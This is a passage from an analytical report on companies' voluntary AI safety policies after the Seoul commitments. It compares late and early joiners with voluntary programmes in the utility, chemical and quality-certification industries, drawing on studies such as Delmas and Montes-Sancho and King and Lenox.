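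Even the best policies scored low. The median was 18%, and a company that adopted the strongest of the twelve policies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They mainly object that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word.

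Some policies also lack things that signatories agreed to in the Seoul text. METR found no capability thresholds in the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, although each signatory had promised to say when a severe risk would become intolerable. Cohere's policy also has no conditions for halting development or deployment. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing solely on catastrophes.

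A company's conduct can also be better or worse than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. The Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed the policy as substantially implemented, based on xAI's answers to a company survey.

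The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. They gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D for safety frameworks.

The index's experts also gave two signatories that didn't publish a policy the same grades for their safety frameworks as two companies that never signed. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed at Seoul and got a D−, the same as Alibaba. Mistral AI also signed and got an F, the same as DeepSeek. With only two pairs of companies, this could be coincidence. None of the four later signatories is in the index.

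### How the policies changed

A company can publish a policy to meet a deadline, weaken it later and remain on the Seoul list. Seven of the twelve companies have issued at least one new version, and all seven were among the first signatories. Zhu compared the successive versions promise by promise. Of the existing promises that changed in substance, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new promises, and if those count as changes, that share falls to about 48%.

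Zhu found that companies did not clearly identify 64% of substantive changes in their changelogs or announcements, and that they were less likely to identify weaker promises than stronger ones. He warns against inferring intent, since the people who write a changelog may just want to describe what is new. The coding is also less independent than it might be, because Claude models did the first round and all the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes.

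By late March 2025, Meta had replaced its policy with a new file under the same version number. The first file covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but the new file dropped the words "match or". A model that only matched the most advanced ones would therefore fall outside the policy, though the Seoul definition includes it. Under the new wording, a company could claim to match the leading developers without taking on any duties.

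xAI's policy of December 2025 required its models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a standard test before release. Six months later a general statement about acceptable risk had replaced that figure, and xAI published no account of the change.

The leading developers have also retreated from their most demanding Seoul promise, which was to stop if a model is too risky. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

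Magic and Nvidia, the two later signatories with policies, have never issued a second version, and neither have the earlier signatories Amazon, Cohere and G42. This could be neglect, but many revisions have loosened promises, so an old policy may be stricter than a new one.

### Symbolic participation and motive

The eight signatories that still had no policy nineteen months after the deadline are the clearest cases so far of symbolic participation in AI. Six of them signed on the first day, so symbolic participation is not limited to companies that join late. The eight may still have kept promises that outsiders can't easily check, such as assigning staff to safety work.

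The four later signatories behaved too differently to suggest a single motive. Magic had a policy long before it signed, which suggests that it took the subject seriously. But by calling the document an "AGI Readiness Policy", it also told investors that it expected to build AGI. Nvidia kept its promise within days, which could reflect concern about safety or a desire to impress governments. MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing, which would make them look less like OpenAI's equals if anyone were checking.

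Cohere comes closest to the pattern we would expect if companies signed to claim parity, which is a bold claim about their models followed by thin safety work. Sixteen months after telling senators that it was a frontier developer, it published the policy that scored lowest of the twelve. But Cohere says it left some of the most extreme risks out of that policy because research on whether models could act autonomously or copy themselves is too immature to rely on. Its chief executive had also called talk of doomsday a distraction well before the company signed at Seoul. A company that sincerely held this view would have written a similar policy and received a similar score.

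## Late joiners in environmental and quality programmes

Most later signatories of the White House commitments scored lower than the first seven, but sixteen companies are too few to show whether late joiners generally do less. Voluntary programmes in older industries offer a better test. Some ran for years with more than a hundred members and dealt with measurable quantities, such as tons of carbon dioxide or pounds of toxic chemicals. Researchers could therefore compare companies that joined with those that stayed out, and sometimes early joiners with late ones.

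### The Climate Challenge programme

In 1993 President Clinton promised to return US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000, and his administration looked into a system of tradable permits. Electric utilities produced about 40% of the country's carbon dioxide and wanted to avoid new rules. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme with the Department of Energy that ran from 1995 to 2000. Each utility that joined set its own target, reported its progress every year and met officials from time to time. The department reviewed the reports but did not penalise utilities for missing their targets, and they could leave at any time.

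Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities that generated 61% of US electricity. They counted 62 as early joiners because they had signed at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after more than a year of negotiating the rules. Another 21 joined late, between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 never joined. The split between early and late joiners is the same as that between first and later signatories of an AI framework, except that the early utilities had helped to design the programme.

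Directly comparing the emissions of utilities that joined with those that didn't could mislead, because whatever leads a utility to join may also lead it to pollute less. Delmas and Montes-Sancho therefore first used each utility's circumstances a year earlier to estimate how likely it was to join early, join late or stay out. They then used those probabilities, instead of the utility's actual decision, to explain how many tons of carbon dioxide it emitted per megawatt-hour from 1996 to 2000. This second step also accounted for each utility's fuel, the age of its plants, mergers and some state policies.

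A utility certain to join early emitted 0.486 tons less per megawatt-hour than one certain to stay out (standard error 0.180). Late joiners emitted an estimated 0.194 tons more than utilities that stayed out (standard error 0.223), and all participants together emitted an estimated 0.055 tons less (standard error 0.152), but neither difference was statistically detectable. Delmas and Montes-Sancho concluded that early joiners had cooperated substantively and late joiners only symbolically.

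The estimated effect for early joiners is so large that it is hard to believe. American utilities emitted an average of 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, so a fall of 0.486 tons would be a 70% cut in four years. A large utility could hardly have managed that without replacing most of its power stations. The paper reports a decrease of 14.1%, which is 70% divided by five years. The margin of error is also wide, from about 0.13 to 0.84 tons, and a fall at the upper end would leave an average utility with negative emissions.

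It is also uncertain whether joining led the early joiners to cut their emissions. The second stage models the level of a utility's emissions rather than the change, and includes no figure from before the programme, so part of the gap may already have existed in 1994. The two-stage method also assumes that factors such as a greener congressional delegation affected emissions only by making a utility more likely to join, but the same politics might have led the utility to burn less coal anyway.

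Delmas and Montes-Sancho compared early and late joiners separately with utilities that did not join, but published no direct test of one group against the other. Their two estimates differ by 0.68 tons. If the errors were independent, that would be about 2.4 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that early and late joiners were different kinds of company, and weaker evidence that the programme changed either group.

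### Why researchers expected late joiners to do less

The prediction comes from sociology. Organisations may adopt a practice because it solves a problem or because respectable organisations are expected to have it. In the second case, they can get most of the benefit by adopting the practice on paper and carrying on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling.

Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) studied how American cities adopted civil service reform, which replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. Early adopters tended to reform because they needed to, and a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would. Those characteristics did not predict which cities reformed later, which suggests that later adopters were following the others. Researchers could look for the same change in AI. If the gap between a company's models and the best ones predicted who signed safety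 commitments early but not who signed late, the later companies would look more like imitators than companies with their own reasons to sign.

James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) found something similar in American hospitals that introduced total quality management, a set of methods for finding and fixing the causes of mistakes. Early adopters wanted to work more efficiently and adapted the methods to their own needs, while later adopters took the standard version and wanted legitimacy, meaning that others would regard them as properly run.

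Eitan Naveh, Alfred Marcus and Hyoung Koo Moon (2004) studied ISO 9000, an international quality management standard. According to Delmas and Montes-Sancho, Naveh et al. found that first movers outperformed second movers because the standard met a need that first movers already had, while second movers adopted it under outside pressure.

All three studies cover practices that can help the organisation that adopts them. A hospital that makes fewer mistakes saves money, whereas a utility that cuts its carbon emissions mostly helps other people. An AI safety pledge may help the company if testing catches faults that would have annoyed customers, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who aren't its customers. We therefore can't assume that early signatories signed because they needed the practices they pledged to adopt.

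### Early joiners were the ones under pressure

The utilities under the most pressure joined Climate Challenge early, whereas they should have joined late if late adopters are the ones who give in to pressure. The table converts Delmas and Montes-Sancho's estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of the first outcome in the column heading, rather than the second, were twice as high for utilities with the characteristic as for those without it.

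| Characteristic of the utility | Joining early, not late | Joining early, not staying out | Joining late, not staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's members of Congress voted with environmental groups 10 points more often | 1.2 | 1.2 | No clear difference |
| Belonged to the trade association | 2.2 | 2.4 | No clear difference |
| Among the four largest sellers in its state | 3.4 | 2.8 | No clear difference |
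| One more subsidiary | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| One step up the scale of spending on air pollution controls | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0.93 |

Early joiners also spent more on dealing with regulators, which Delmas and Montes-Sancho treat as a sign of dependence on those regulators. On every measure of political pressure, visibility and closeness to the industry, late joiners looked like utilities that never joined. Late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than either early joiners or utilities that never joined.

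These results show that early adopters were responding to outside pressures and incentives as well as trying to do their work better. A utility that expected strict rules had reason to act before politicians decided, and to show them that voluntary cuts could work. A prominent utility also knew that regulators and campaigners might check on it. The department had suggested that early cuts might earn credit under a future law, so utilities that had already invested stood to gain by recording their efforts.

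Late joiners may have faced a different kind of pressure. Nine months after the programme began, a non-profit organisation put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. A utility in that position could have answered that criticism by signing, without cutting its emissions. Fear of regulation may therefore have led some utilities to join early and cut their emissions, while others joined late to avoid being singled out and did little. This explanation for the late joiners is a guess, since the study didn't measure which utilities had been criticised for staying out.

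Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest another motive, which is close to the claim of parity. Late joiners may have wanted to be associated with greener companies. The late joiners' low spending on pollution controls is consistent with this motive, because a company with a poor record has more to gain from the association. But it is equally consistent with only wanting to stop campaigners from complaining. And a utility that joined to share in another's green reputation was claiming to be as responsible as the other utility, not as good at generating electricity.

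The early joiners put up with this because a prominent member that left in protest would have drawn attention and might have brought down a programme that was keeping regulation away. Late joiners could believe that nobody would miss their contribution. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had already committed to reductions of 44 million metric tons, almost half of what the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. An earlier draft of *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, subtitled "Are late joiners the free riders?", warned that symbolic members could endanger the whole programme.

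American environmental officials have usually recruited well-known, successful companies first in the hope that others would follow. The White House did much the same in 2023. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that the quality of the first members doesn't guarantee the quality of later ones, and recommend levels of membership based on performance, as in the LEED scheme for green buildings. In an AI framework, levels would also reduce dilution, because outsiders could see which signatories had done the work. But this would only make membership a clearer signal of safety, since a follower with a modest model could reach the top level through excellent safety practices.

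### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

Trade associations don't often impose environmental codes on their members, because members can complain or leave. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, finds them in industries that the public sees as undisciplined, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Chemical manufacturing was one of these industries. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so the industry's poor reputation hurt careful companies too.

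The chemical industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices, but the codes didn't limit how much pollution a company could emit. A company could in principle meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed itself once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider checked it. A decade later, the association hadn't expelled any member for falling short.

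King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the government's record of toxic releases from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. This measure of outcomes is more careful than any that exists for AI safety.

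Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in a company's yearly improvement, but unlikely to be due to chance. Measured by total releases, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members by about 2. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during this time, so members were improving too. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led to more improvement among non-members, perhaps because it drew attention to them.

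A second version of the analysis compares each company with itself over time, so it depends on companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. The difference was too uncertain to separate from zero, and there was no sign that companies became cleaner faster after joining late. This agrees with the Climate Challenge result, but Responsible Care's original members didn't do better than outsiders either, so joining early didn't indicate a better company in this programme.

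The original members were dirtier than similar companies when the programme started, and so were those that joined later. King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to avoid them. Companies whose names or brands business students recognised were more likely to be members in 1990, but recognition didn't clearly predict who joined afterwards. Well-known companies thus tended to join first in both programmes. The AI commitments fit this pattern only loosely, since Apple, one of the world's best-known companies, signed the White House commitments last.

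King and Lenox think a voluntary programme can act as a smoke screen. Without it, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could tell good companies from bad by what they did. Once they all adopt the same code, they look alike, which is pooling in Spence's sense. Poor performers then have a reason to join to hide (adverse selection), and members have a reason to stop trying (moral hazard). Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists both among the main problems of self-regulation, along with free riding.

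American nuclear power companies had a programme that worked better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect their plants. Twice it gave its findings on a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary programme may need penalties from well-informed outsiders. They also noted that there were few nuclear companies and that regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely.

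By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes in its Responsible Care programme with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He added that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. A voluntary programme can therefore begin with empty promises and add checks later, as the 2026 White House accord may be doing.

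### Certificates, auditors and the UN Global Compact

To get an ISO 9000 certificate, a company must pay an accredited auditor to examine how it manages quality, and it must pass the audit. The standard describes procedures and sets few requirements for the quality of the products themselves. Scholars have compared the certificate to a university degree, because buyers can see it but can't easily see how well a supplier is run. Certification also costs a badly organised factory more, because it has more to put right before the audit. In Spence's model, a signal is informative only if there is such a difference in cost.

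Terlaak and King (2006), in *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, tested the idea on American factories over eleven years. Factories grew faster after certification, and operational improvements didn't explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers, which is what one would expect if buyers treated the certificate as evidence of qualities they couldn't observe.

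This study comes closest of all these to the claim of parity. It concerns how competent a company appears, and supports the idea that a signal matters most to people who can't judge for themselves. But a factory gets its certificate by satisfying an auditor, not by appearing on a list with a famous competitor. More than 560,000 sites worldwide had adopted the standards by the mid-2000s, and no buyer would have thought they were all equally good.

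*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* followed all publicly traded American manufacturers that obtained a certificate between 1987 and 1997. After they decided to seek one, their financial performance improved relative to that of similar companies. Three years after certification, the improvement was clear against every comparison group, although its size and timing varied between groups. The improvement could mean that customers trusted the certificate or that preparing for the audit had made the companies more efficient, and the financial results alone can't separate the two.

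The United Nations Global Compact has no such auditor. Members promise to support principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption, and to publish regular reports on their progress. Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010. Members did worse than non-members on the costly and fundamental parts of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash blame the lack of monitoring and enforcement, which lets companies gain goodwill from membership without paying for expensive changes.

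The studies measured different outcomes, so they do not establish that auditing made the difference. The audited standard brought measurable benefits to the factories themselves, as certified factories grew faster. Responsible Care and the Global Compact, which were unaudited, promised broad reforms to help the public, and their members did no better than outsiders. None of these studies shows that audits would have made chemical companies cleaner. If the Climate Challenge results are right, the early joiners did well without any outside auditor, apparently because they expected politicians and regulators to be watching.

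### How far the results apply to AI

The older studies give good reason to expect some companies to join a voluntary programme and change little, especially when nobody checks. They give less reason to expect this mainly of late joiners. Early joiners did better in Climate Challenge, and so did the first companies to adopt ISO 9000 in the study by Naveh, Marcus and Moon, but the original members of Responsible Care did no better than outsiders. The earlier of the 2023 White House cohorts also did better, but this comparison has the same weakness as the one in Climate Challenge, because the companies that signed first had probably done more beforehand.

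Poor conduct is harder to interpret among AI companies than among utilities. Every utility that burned coal had emissions to cut, whether it joined in 1995 or 1998, so one that did nothing had clearly failed to contribute. But some later signatories of the White House commitments had few dangerous capabilities to test for, so a low score is weaker evidence that they made no effort. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure what each company did against the risks its own products posed, just as King and Lenox allowed for the size and type of each plant.

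There is no agreed measure of the risks that AI safety commitments are meant to reduce. Carbon dioxide emissions can be measured in tons and compared across power stations, but the accidents an AI company prevents cannot be counted. Researchers have mostly scored what AI companies publish, which is like checking whether a chemical company says it follows the Responsible Care codes. Such statements can be poor evidence of results. Responsible Care's members filed self-assessments every year but reduced their pollution no faster than their competitors.

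A small sample would be a problem even with a perfect measure. If researchers had studied 16 utilities like those in Climate Challenge instead of 132, the standard error on the early joiners' effect would have been roughly 0.52 tons. They couldn't have distinguished the effect of 0.486 tons from zero, even though it was large enough to be hard to believe.

The political setting also differs. Any qualifying utility could join Climate Challenge, so each largely chose when to join, whereas the White House decided which AI companies to approach and when. The utilities also knew what kind of law they were trying to prevent. The threat of regulation is one of the conditions that would make late signing likely in AI, but companies have had to guess whether governments would require testing, require licences or do nothing.

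The older programmes offer very little evidence about technical standing. Nobody seems to have asked whether joining Climate Challenge made a utility look better at engineering, or whether signing the Global Compact made a manufacturer's products look more advanced. Only the work on ISO 9000 deals with how competent a company appears, and even that certificate was about management. The external audits that the 2026 accord requires would probably work similarly. A customer could take a good audit as a sign that the company runs its safety controls well, and might then assume that its models are good too, although the auditor would have examined only the controls.
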